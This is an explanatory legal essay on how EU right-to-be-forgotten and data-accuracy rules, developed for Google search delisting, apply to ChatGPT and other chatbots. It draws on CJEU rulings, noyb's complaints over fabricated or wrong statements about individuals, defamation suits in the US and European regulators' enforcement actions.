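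OpenAI has no separate factor for whether a journalist published the information or whether it is only opinion. A reviewer can check both on a web page, but a model's answer may not come from any single page. Like the Working Party, OpenAI treats no single factor as decisive, though it adds that one heavily weighted factor may outweigh several others.

OpenAI's page also does not mention the presumption in favour of a person who objects, though the presumption binds OpenAI wherever Article 21 applies.

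### A student's flyer and a seven-year sentence

Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* includes short, anonymised accounts of real decisions. Two of them show how a reviewer would apply OpenAI's factors to facts that Google has already judged.

The Austrian data protection authority asked Google to delist 12 pages on behalf of someone involved in a fraternity event. The invitation flyer contained prohibited nationalist lyrics, which led to legal proceedings against the person, but these were later dropped. Google delisted all 12 pages because the person had been a student at the time and was not politically active.

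Most of OpenAI's factors favour removal. The person had no public role, and the proceedings ended without a conviction. The lyrics might also suggest a political opinion, which is sensitive data under EU law. If ChatGPT mentioned the proceedings but not that they were dropped, the accuracy factor would favour removal too.

But OpenAI could fix that omission by having ChatGPT add the outcome. The answer would then be accurate, so the accuracy factor would no longer help the former student. An employer who asked about the student would still learn about the lyrics, so OpenAI would have to decide whether completing the answer was enough to make it fair. Google could not rewrite the 12 pages, so it could only keep or remove each link.

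The effect of granting the request is also harder to judge. After Google's decision, a researcher studying nationalism in fraternities could still find the pages by searching for the event or the lyrics. If OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from ever connecting the student with the flyer, the same researcher could not learn from ChatGPT whom the authorities had pursued. The block would cover both that question and general questions about the former student, even though the public has a stronger interest in the first.

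In the Belgian case, a social worker asked Google to delist five news articles about a person sentenced in 2006 to seven years in prison for the rape and sexual abuse of a family member and two other minors. Google refused to delist four of the articles because of the severity of the crime, the sentence and the time that had passed since it ended, and asked for more information about the fifth.

OpenAI would probably refuse as well, but its published factors support that result less directly. Its factor on convictions covers the age of the information and its continuing relevance, but not severity, which was the first reason Google gave. The requester seems to be a private individual and the conviction is now 20 years old, so a reviewer who kept to the listed factors would have to rely mostly on the public interest to justify a refusal, such as the interest of a parent choosing a babysitter.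 OpenAI describes its factors as examples, so a reviewer may still consider severity, but a requester reading the list would not know how much it counts.

The victims make the case harder because if ChatGPT states that a named person abused a relative, it may also identify the relative, especially to someone who knows the family. OpenAI's factor on children covers information relating to "a person who was a child" at the time, which describes the victims as well as it would a young offender. On this reading, a factor that normally helps the requester could justify withholding part of the answer to protect someone else. For example, ChatGPT could mention the conviction but leave out the family relationship.

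Google could leave four of the articles in its results while it waited for more information about the fifth. This has no obvious equivalent for a language model. If a model learned about the crime from all five articles, OpenAI could not suspend only what it learned from the fifth.

### Judging a sentence instead of a page

A reviewer at Google and a searcher who clicks on the link can both see who published the page and when, and read the context. Someone who sees that an article dates from 2006 knows to ask what has happened since.

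ChatGPT may combine the article with a recent company profile and describe the person as "an accountant convicted of fraud", with no hint that the two facts are decades apart. Both facts may be accurate, but together they suggest that the conviction is recent or relates to the person's current work. If the answer relies on retrieval, a citation can help users notice the gap in time. Facts the model learned in training have no direct link back to the source documents, as Staufer points out, so the reviewer may have to judge their age and relevance without seeing the original context.

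A chatbot may also mention a conviction when nobody has asked about it. Search engines can do this too, as when someone looking for a person's phone number finds a court report, but the report appears in a list of links, usually after a search on that person's name. A chatbot could mention the conviction while helping a manager write a reference or a neighbour write a birthday card. The public interest in the conviction is much weaker in those situations than when a business partner asks directly about past fraud.

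A chatbot can be fairer than a search engine in one respect, because it could leave out someone's health and still discuss their business record. Delisting applies to a whole page, even if only one paragraph is objectionable. Some reports about NT1 included old information about his health, but Warby saw no case for removing links to the whole story because of that detail. In NT2's case, he noted that a court delisting a page should consider the loss of other, relevant information. A chatbot has this advantage only if its filter can tell one fact from another, which OpenAI's filter on Jonathan Turley's name could not do.

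### The case for more suppression, and for less

The argument for more suppression starts with the CJEU's concern in *Google Spain* that searching for a person's name can produce a profile of them. The Working Party relied on the same concern when it said that delisting should not generally apply to a newspaper's own search tool, which covers only one site and cannot produce a complete profile. If the harm grows with the amount of information a tool brings together, a chatbot that collects the facts and writes the profile should face at least as strong a presumption in favour of privacy as Google does. The case is stronger because chatbots can leave out dates and disclose information that the user did not ask for.

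Producing text is not enough to qualify for the exemption for journalism, though a chatbot company might argue that its product writes text, as a newspaper does, and so deserves more protection for free expression than a search engine. Warby rejected Google's claim to that exemption in the NT1 and NT2 cases because Google had not processed the data solely for journalistic purposes. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about recipes and tax returns would face the same difficulty.

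The presumption in favour of privacy is easier to accept when its effect is small, as the Working Party expected of delisting. A block that covers every question withholds more from the public, which is an argument for less suppression. The presumption was already controversial for search engines. *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* (2025) argues that the CJEU should have given freedom of expression the same weight as privacy and data protection. According to Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe*, the two sides do have equal weight in principle in Europe, and the circumstances decide which prevails. On that view, a block that covers every question needs a better justification than one that covers only searches on a name.

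Supporters of broad blocks can answer that the information is still on the web for anyone who wants to look it up. Google similarly argued against NT1 that delisting would do him little good because other websites would still carry the story. Warby rejected this argument because few people would find the information without a search engine. "Accessibility is not the same thing as actual access", he wrote. As people come to rely on chatbots in the same way, his point supports arguments both for and against blocks. When users look no further than the chatbot, a damaging answer does more harm and a block hides more information.

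The argument for suppression is strongest when a chatbot volunteers an old fact or includes it in a general description of someone, and weakest when a user asks about an event or has a specific reason to ask about a person's conduct. A company could apply different rules to these cases. The closest equivalent to delisting would be to withhold Weber's conviction when someone asks who he is, but still answer a question about the theft from the sports club.

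Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a complete block, because a user could ask about the theft and then ask who committed it. Delisting has the same weakness, since the article about the theft still names Weber. The public rarely has enough interest in a home address, or in a medical detail about someone with no public role, to justify leaving this gap, so a complete block is easier to defend. A company that blocks every answer about a conviction or a professional scandal should have to show why a narrower block, or an answer that includes the date and the outcome, would not protect the person well enough.

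Changing the source can sometimes spare a company from having to choose between privacy and the public interest. *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* suggests that search engines might index notices like the one about Costeja's auction for only a few years, and that countries should reconsider publishing court rulings online without proper anonymisation. Publishing a ruling without names would give future models less to learn about the people involved while keeping the legal reasoning public. It would not change what a model has already learned from earlier copies.

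## When the statement is false

A requester should have an easy case once a statement is shown to be false, since nobody needs to read about a crime that a bookkeeper didn't commit. The hard part is deciding how to show that it is false and who must do so. The CJEU answered both questions for search engines in December 2022, in *TU and RE v Google* (case C-460/20).

### What a search engine can ask for

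Two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model, saying the articles contained false claims. Google refused because the articles concerned the managers' professional lives and it did not know whether the claims were accurate, according to *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on its judgment in the case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had asked the CJEU whether it mattered that the managers could have sued the publisher instead.

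The CJEU held that requesters must prove that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate, but they don't have to win a case against the publisher first. They need only supply evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find. If that evidence makes the falsehood obvious, the search engine must delist the page. Otherwise, it may keep the link, and the requester can turn to a data protection authority or a court, which can check the facts and order delisting.

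A search engine must delist an article if the requester has a court decision against the publisher that found a significant part of the article inaccurate, even provisionally. If a case about the article's accuracy is still pending, a search engine that knows about the case must add a warning to the results.

The search engine doesn't have to investigate the facts or ask the publisher for its side. The court thought this was too much to expect, given a search engine's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". It also feared that search engines with this duty would delist almost automatically to avoid the work, which would make accurate articles hard to find.

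In *Introductory Note to Case C-460/20*, Ulgen criticises the court for setting a high burden of proof without explaining how a person can meet it. Search engines can interpret "manifest" for themselves. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had wanted them to hear the publisher's side where possible. Ulgen also notes that the court did not consider Article 18 of the GDPR, which lets a person who disputes the accuracy of data have its use suspended while the controller checks it.

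OpenAI's policy on removing personal data from ChatGPT's responses closely resembles the court's rule. Requesters must explain why the information is wrong and provide reliable evidence. OpenAI assesses accuracy from what they send and says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". But the CJEU requires a search engine to delist when the inaccuracy is manifest, while OpenAI says only that clearly incorrect information, especially where a court decision has clarified the position, "may weigh in favour of removal".

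### A claim with no page behind it

Suppose a user reads in a ChatGPT answer that Martin Weber, the bookkeeper with the spent conviction, was convicted again in 2019, this time of fraud, and no source contains this claim. If a newspaper had made the mistake, Weber could show that the report was about someone else, or ask for a correction and send it to Google. With a fabricated statement, he may have no court, case number or author to check, and he has to prove that something never happened. An official criminal record might be enough to disprove a conviction, but no authority certifies that a man has never been accused of harassment.

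Weber may also have trouble showing that ChatGPT produces the claim at all. Suppose the conviction appears in one in 50 answers about him. A reviewer who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it (0.98^20), and would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if 500 people ask about Weber in a year, about ten of them will read that he is a fraudster.

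The CJEU's reasons for not requiring Google to investigate are much weaker when a language model fabricates a statement. Google would have had to question an outside publisher about events Google knew nothing about. A fabricated statement has no outside publisher, because OpenAI's own system wrote it. OpenAI may not be able to find out what Weber did in 2019, but it can check which pages ChatGPT retrieved, search the web, and search whatever training data it still has. If OpenAI finds no source for the conviction, it has good reason to stop ChatGPT from mentioning it, whether or not Weber can prove his innocence.

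A Munich court considered Google's AI Overviews to be the company's own words and held Google liable for false claims in them, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). If the ruling stands, companies that generate answers will find it harder to claim the limited responsibility of a search engine.

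The part of *TU and RE* about photographs may suit chatbots better than the part about articles. The managers also wanted Google to remove thumbnails of them from its image results. The court held that Google must judge the thumbnails as they appear in the results, with any text displayed beside them but without the context of the original page. By analogy, OpenAI would judge a sentence about Weber as a user reads it. An answer that gives a false impression would then count as inaccurate even if every source page is correct.

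Lawyers also disagree about whether data protection law covers every fabricated statement. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such a statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A story that casts Weber as a pirate would presumably fall outside the law. An answer to "Who is Martin Weber?" looks factual, so this distinction probably wouldn't help OpenAI much in the cases people complain about.

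### Can the public have an interest in a falsehood?

Under *TU and RE*, freedom of expression can't justify keeping a link once a significant part of the information proves false. The public's right to information does not include a right to false information, even about people in public life. A minister therefore has as strong a claim as a shop assistant to have a link to a report of an invented conviction removed. OpenAI's policy treats no single factor as decisive. Read literally, it would allow OpenAI to keep a false statement about a prominent person, which the CJEU's rule does not allow.

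The rule applies only to factual claims. A requester can't prove that "ruthless" is false, because it is a value judgement. The court also thought it disproportionate to delist a whole article over a minor error, since readers would lose everything else in it. This exception is of little help to a chatbot company that can remove the error and leave the rest of the answer alone.

Sometimes the public has an interest in knowing that a false statement exists. Someone who asks whether ChatGPT once invented a harassment accusation against Jonathan Turley should be able to get a truthful answer, which has to mention the accusation. A filter that blocks every mention of the accusation would also block the denial.

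### A birthday OpenAI would not correct

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong dates when asked for an unnamed public figure's birthday (*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, 2024). Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the information.

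OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. It could block data in response to prompts containing his name, but this would affect all the information about him. He also asked for a copy of his data, and noyb says OpenAI disclosed nothing about what it processed, where the data came from or who had received it.

Schrems could have met the CJEU's standard of proof with a passport, but OpenAI apparently had no way to block or replace one fact about him without affecting the others. Its reply in effect left him to choose between a wrong birthday and no answers about him at all.

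The complaint has moved slowly. The Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement, then concluded in September 2024 that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

### Murders that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's data protection authority that March, points out that the answer also correctly gave him three sons and named his home town, Trondheim, as the place where the deaths occurred. A neighbour who recognised those details would have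 had more reason to believe the rest.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb then based its case on the GDPR's accuracy principle in Article 5, which requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This approach puts more of the work on OpenAI than *TU and RE* puts on a search engine. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that its answers about Holmen are accurate. It also suggested a fine and asked for a temporary restriction on using Holmen's data during the investigation.

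By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI had released a version that searched the web when users asked who someone was. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb welcomes the change but warns that the incorrect data may remain in the model. It adds that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so Holmen's own chat could have become training data. In its view, only retraining the whole model would give him certainty.

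noyb may be wrong to assume that the model ever stored the story. As heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains, a chatbot can make a false claim about someone without having stored it anywhere. But the model could still be prone to inventing something similar. Web search makes this less likely only if the product runs a search and finds useful pages, and there may be few pages about a private person.

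Outsiders have found the original answer difficult to investigate. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that its journalists could not reproduce the claims with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Holmen had asked about his brother and other matters earlier in the conversation, but noyb published only a screenshot of the final answer. noyb says the false claims also appeared in other accounts, but it has not shared the evidence. noyb also searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder case, which is about the best evidence anyone could get that the claim has no source.

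OpenAI is in a better position than the journalists because the complaint includes a permanent link to the conversation. OpenAI can read the earlier messages and see whether they led ChatGPT toward the story. If it refused to act because a reviewer could not reproduce the answer, it would be ignoring the best evidence available.

The Irish DPC has led the case since June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing. A court might also annul any fine, as a Rome court did in March 2026 with Italy's €15 million penalty against OpenAI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

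### The right crime, the wrong man

Some false statements start from accurate reports. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whose name OpenAI later put in a filter, as guilty of bribery he had helped to expose. Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, found that Microsoft Copilot described him as having committed crimes he had reported on. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft in Maryland because a Bing search using ChatGPT had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.

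These mistakes are easier to disprove than the murders falsely attributed to Holmen. Bernklau can produce the original article, which names him as the author and someone else as the defendant. But removing the article from retrieval would be a poor fix, because it is accurate and he wrote it. Microsoft would need to stop Copilot from describing him as the defendant while still letting it say that he reported on the trial. A filter that checks only for his name near the word "convicted" could not distinguish the false statement from the true one.

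### Notice and blocking

In *Large Libel Models* (2023), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a different way to divide the work. He started from US defamation law, which requires public officials and public figures to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Private individuals usually have to show at least negligence. A company that designs a chatbot doesn't know which false statements the chatbot will make about which people, so the stricter test seems almost impossible to meet.

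In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh argues that the company knows a statement is false once someone tells it. In his example, a chatbot invents a federal prosecution of a man, R.R., and quotations about it from real publications. R.R. notifies the company. An employee searches the publications, finds that the quotations don't exist, and adds the allegation to a table of statements that the product must not make. Software then checks each answer against the table before the user sees it. If the company instead does nothing and the chatbot repeats the allegation, the company is acting with knowledge or recklessness.

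Like the CJEU, Volokh would not make the company investigate a real dispute, such as when a chatbot accurately repeats a credible newspaper and the person says the newspaper is wrong. But he would expect it to check whether a quotation or source exists. Under this approach, Weber would not have to prove that he committed no fraud in 2019. He would report the statement, and OpenAI would look for a source. This suits fabricated statements better than the test of manifest inaccuracy does, because the company can find out whether a source exists.

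Volokh concedes that the filter would miss some rewordings of the allegation and block some harmless answers. He thinks the law should require reasonable steps rather than a perfect filter, and that a company claiming that blocking is unworkable should have to prove it in court. He worries about people who ask an ordinary question about R.R. and believe the answer, not about users who deliberately get around the filter, since those users will probably know that the result is unreliable.

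Cost is another objection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* acknowledges that allowing any claims against AI companies will lead to many more, including unsound ones. Volokh replies that newspapers face the same burden. When the subject of a story tells a reporter that an accusation is false, the reporter has to look into it, however many such calls the newspaper receives. The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper chooses whom to write about, while a chatbot will answer questions about almost anyone. A company worried about lawsuits could also block whatever people complain about without checking whether the complaints are valid, which is the outcome the CJEU feared for search engines.

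The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* discusses what Volokh considers perhaps the strongest argument for protecting AI companies, that their output can be a valuable first step in research, which the user can then verify. That argument works for a historian, but a landlord with ten applicants may reject the one a chatbot calls a fraudster. Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes don't solve the problem. Volokh compares its output to gossip, which can damage a reputation even when listeners know it is unreliable. noyb similarly argues that, under the GDPR, a disclaimer cannot remove the duty to keep data accurate.

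A later proposal from the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, would limit liability to fabricated claims that can't be traced to a source and that the user did not request or suggest. The person the claim is about would also have to give notice of the exact prompt and output. The condition about users is sensible because someone who asks for an invented scandal knows it is invented. The notice requirement would be a serious obstacle for people like Hood, who learned of the false statements from others and may not have had the original prompt.

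Notice-and-blocking also does nothing about harm that occurs before the notice. Holmen happened to ask about himself. If he hadn't, his neighbours could have read the story for months before he knew to report it.

### The American lawsuits

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that this protection may not apply if a court regards a chatbot's answer as the company's own product. Plaintiffs would still have to prove fault. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, told CJR that courts will surely find a way to impose liability, but that the challenge is to shift the focus to the mental state of the people who create the AI. If those people were notified of an error, a court can examine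 what they did next.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that in May 2025 a Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in the suit brought by Mark Walters, even though ChatGPT's statement was indisputably false. Plaintiffs in American defamation cases must prove more than falsity.

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit against Google on July 24, 2026. Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. He also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. The judge, Meghan Adams, called this theory sensational but would not reject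 it before the parties had exchanged evidence. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. The ruling does not establish that Google defamed him. Starbuck had also sued Meta over a false claim that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, but he later dropped that case.

Businesses may find it easier than individuals to prove harm. Wolf River, a company suing Google, can point to contracts that customers ended because of false statements, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). If a landlord or employer rejects an applicant after reading a chatbot's answer, the applicant will often never learn why.

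## Who decides, and who can overrule them

Few people who object to a search result or a chatbot's answer go to court. The company that runs the product decides their request, and usually nobody outside the company reviews the decision.

### From a software check to a judge

According to Google, software first determines whether a delisting request is straightforward enough to automate or needs a manual review. Trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside vendors, do the manual reviews and can pass difficult cases to senior staff and lawyers. Google's transparency report once described every request as manually reviewed, but under its 2026 FAQ, software, a reviewer or both may process a request.

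Google doesn't explain which decisions software can make alone. Some of the common reasons it lists need no judgement, such as a broken web address or a repeated request about the same page, but others require it. For example, Google often delists pages that relate solely to someone's health or religion, and two lawyers might disagree about whether an article on a bishop's illness fits that description.

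If Google refuses, the requester can ask a local data protection authority to review the decision, and the authority can order Google to delist the page. Either side can challenge the authority's decision in court. Google did so after Spain's AEPD sided with Costeja, and the four people in *GC and Others* did so after the CNIL closed their complaints. A requester can also skip the authority and sue Google, as NT1 and NT2 did. If a case raises an unsettled question of EU law, the national court can refer it to the CJEU, as happened with Costeja, who waited more than four years for an answer. The CJEU's answer then guides Google's later decisions.

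### What a website owner can do

Google tries to notify website owners when it delists their pages, and an owner who receives a notice can ask Google to reconsider. An editor may know something the reviewer missed, for example that the private individual in a ten-year-old article is now running for mayor. But the notice contains no personal data about the requester. If the article names nine people, the editor has to guess which of them made the request before explaining why the article should still appear in searches for that person's name.

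Google's FAQ describes no further step for a site owner who loses the second review. The GDPR lets people complain to an authority about the use of their own data, but this doesn't help a newspaper whose article disappears from a search. The newspaper could sue Google, but it would need to find a legal right to appear in a private company's search results.

### A private company as judge

Critics have long objected to a private company deciding these cases. In 2014, Google set up an advisory council of outside experts, which published its report in February 2015. One member, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, wrote in the report that he opposed a legal system that makes a commercial company judge people's rights to expression and privacy and gives publishers no proper appeal.

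Edward Lee, a law professor, argued in *Recognizing Rights in Real Time* (2016) that Google acts like a private administrative agency because it develops detailed rules, applies them to individual cases and enforces the results. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, argued in *The Right Tools* (2018) that a company risks a large fine if it wrongly refuses a request but rarely pays anything if it wrongly grants one, so a cautious company will grant doubtful requests. Google's record doesn't fit this prediction perfectly, since the company has refused many requests and defended some of those refusals before the CJEU, though a company with fewer lawyers might give in sooner.

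Defenders of the system reply that no public body could handle so many requests. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, answered 4,288 complaints in 2025, and its board adopted 807 decisions, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). Those figures cover subjects from telemarketing to hospital records, while Google alone has received delisting requests for millions of links. The volume is a good reason to let companies decide first, but it doesn't explain why they should hear only the requester before they do.

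The right to appeal, which defenders also cite, protects requesters from wrongful refusals but does little about wrongful delistings. Requesters have no reason to contest a delisting they asked for, searchers don't know that a link is missing, and publishers can object only to Google.

### How often refusals stand

There is little evidence on how often authorities and courts reverse Google's decisions. In 2015, the BBC reported that the UK's data protection authority disagreed with Google in about a quarter of the refusals it had reviewed. That figure is old, and people with strong cases may be more likely to complain, so the error rate among all refusals could be lower. It also doesn't measure how often Google delists results it should have kept.

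The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) covers erasure requests to organisations of all kinds. During 2025, 32 authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 answered. Of those respondents, 431 were in the public sector, and about half of these were local authorities. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years.

The controllers that received requests tended to reject either very few or more than half. Authorities that had carried out enforcement actions found the rejections justified overall. But more than a dozen authorities reported problems with how controllers applied the exceptions to the right to erasure. Some controllers applied an exception automatically, without examining the individual case. Some online newspapers cited freedom of expression without documenting how they had weighed it against the requester's privacy. Some controllers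 couldn't count the requests they had rejected.

The report has no separate results for search engines or chatbot companies, and the practices of a town hall that receives one request every few years reveal little about how Google's reviewers work. However, the report's advice to involve legal or compliance staff in refusals does apply to Google and OpenAI. If software rejects a request on its own, a lawyer might not see it unless the requester complains.

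A complaint doesn't always produce a public decision. Ireland's data protection authority told the EDPB that most of its erasure complaints ended in amicable settlements. A settlement may give the requester everything they wanted, but it leaves no published reasoning for other requesters or companies to follow.

### When a chatbot company decides

OpenAI makes the first decision on requests about ChatGPT, and anyone it refuses can complain to a data protection authority. A local authority can review complaints about Google's search results itself, but complaints about ChatGPT fall under the GDPR's one-stop-shop because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. Under the one-stop-shop, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead on processing that affects people in several countries.

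Suppose OpenAI had refused to hide the old conviction of Martin Weber, the bookkeeper. He could complain to the authority in his German state, which would pass the case to the Irish authority, the DPC. The DPC would investigate and send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which could object to it. If the authorities rejected his complaint, the German authority would issue the rejection, so that he could challenge it in a German court. He could also sue OpenAI directly where he lives.

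The DPC received about 4,400 more cases than it closed in 2025. It received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* reports 11,734 concluded cases in total. Des Hogan, one of the data protection commissioners, said that many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complex. The noyb complaint about ChatGPT's false murder story was still pending more than ten months after it was filed in Norway.

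If OpenAI grants a request, there is usually nobody to object. When Google delists a page, it can notify the page's owner, but no publisher has standing over a sentence that ChatGPT wrote. The sentence may state a fact that the model learned from 20 different pages, or it may be fabricated and have no source at all. Even if OpenAI excludes a specific page from retrieval and its publisher somehow finds out, the publisher has no more right to complain under the GDPR than it would against Google.

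The public's interest is harder still to represent. Another sports club might ask ChatGPT about Weber before making him its treasurer. That club has the best reason to know about the theft, but it has no part in OpenAI's decision and may never learn of it. OpenAI roughly represents the public's interest because it wants its product to give useful answers. But it loses almost nothing by leaving out one bookkeeper's conviction, while refusing his request could lead to a complaint.

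### A €15 million fine, annulled

Cross-Border Data Forum reports that by March 2026, European authorities had issued only one final GDPR enforcement decision on ChatGPT's launch period. This was the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, which a Rome court annulled that month. According to the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante had accused OpenAI of failing to report a data breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, giving people too little information, not checking users' ages, and failing to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. None of the charges concerned how OpenAI had handled an individual's request about ChatGPT's answers.

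The outcome of the case depended on the dates. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act in its own country. The Garante opened the proceedings that led to the fine on January 26, 2024. Twenty days later, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment. The Garante issued the fine that November.

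The judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that sets up in the EU while a case against it is under way, so the judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which is not binding but carries considerable weight. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already issued a final decision.

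The Garante replied that this rule applied only to continuing infringements. It had referred those to Ireland and kept the ones it considered finished before the Irish company gained recognition. It cited a passage in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it concerned "mainly" infringements that continue over time. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that a company is more likely to move during a long infringement than a short one. If the Garante were right, a court would also have to examine an infringement in detail before it could tell which authority had the power to examine it.

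The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the DPC to take up the charges. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, questions whether it can. A lead authority has power over a company because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI's alleged infringements around the launch happened before it was established there. The ruling may therefore have taken the case from the Garante without giving it to another authority. The article also says that about a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. By the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an EU office before the authorities decide them.

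The court's rule is easy to apply because it depends on dates rather than the type of infringement. But it lets a company change its regulator after an investigation has begun, which is a strange advantage to give a latecomer. The CJEU may eventually have to decide whether the lead authority can punish earlier conduct.

This gap matters less for requests about individuals. If OpenAI wrongly refuses Weber's request today, the DPC clearly has the power to act, because OpenAI has an establishment in Ireland. Even the Garante accepted that continuing infringements fell to the DPC.

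The Garante told Cross-Border Data Forum in March that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's full reasoning. A notice on its website, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), describes the annulled decision as "temporarily removed", which may mean the Garante has not given up on it. The press summary of its annual report, published in July 2026, mentions no appeal.

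The annulment hasn't stopped the Garante from fining other AI companies. In July 2026, it imposed a €158,000 fine on the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The violations included a deficient privacy notice and weak protection for minors.

### What regulators achieve without fines

Regulators have changed AI products more through pressure than through penalties. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. In 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. The DPC also took X to the Irish High Court, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok. In February 2026, the DPC opened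 an inquiry into X over reports that users could get Grok to generate sexualised images of real people, including children.

The most useful example for individual requests is the joint investigation of ChatGPT by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial offices. Their report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (May 2026), found that people had inadequate means of accessing, correcting or deleting their personal information, according to DWW's *Canadian Privacy Regulators’ Joint Investigation into ChatGPT Released*.

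OpenAI has since addressed part of this problem. The *Backgrounder*, the regulators' summary from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, reports that OpenAI has developed a way to block specific personal details about a public figure while ChatGPT still provides other information about them. OpenAI earlier told Max Schrems that it couldn't do this when he objected to a wrong birthday. It now handles correction requests through web search, so that ChatGPT can find current public information about the person and use it in an answer.

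OpenAI also promised to test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments (Bronskill and Karadeglija, 2026, *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*). Those reports let the regulators check a whole class of answers, which they could not do through any single complaint. But the public and publishers gain no way to challenge a block, and the new tool makes blocking easier.

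### Who else could judge

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, offers one model for independent review. It lets users take a platform's decision about a post to a dispute body that a national regulator has certified. Both the person who wrote the post and a person who reported it can use the procedure. The dispute body normally has 90 days to decide. The procedure costs users little or nothing, but the outcome binds neither side.

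The article was written for platforms that publish users' posts, so lawmakers would have to extend it to cover search results and chatbot answers. A similar body would probably help a requester like Weber, who could get a second opinion in three months. It would do less for people who want the information kept, because a chatbot's sentence has no human author to defend it, but the body could ask a press organisation or a consumer group to argue their side. It would also need access to the product for testing, since the requester's screenshots can't show how often an answer appears or what else a filter would block.

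The AI companies could instead set up a shared body. Weber would then prove his identity and the age of his conviction once, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI would all receive the same decision. The GDPR provides for industry codes of conduct with independent monitoring bodies, and the EDPB recommends such codes to standardise how organisations handle erasure requests. Each company would remain responsible as a controller, so anyone whose request was refused could still complain to an authority.

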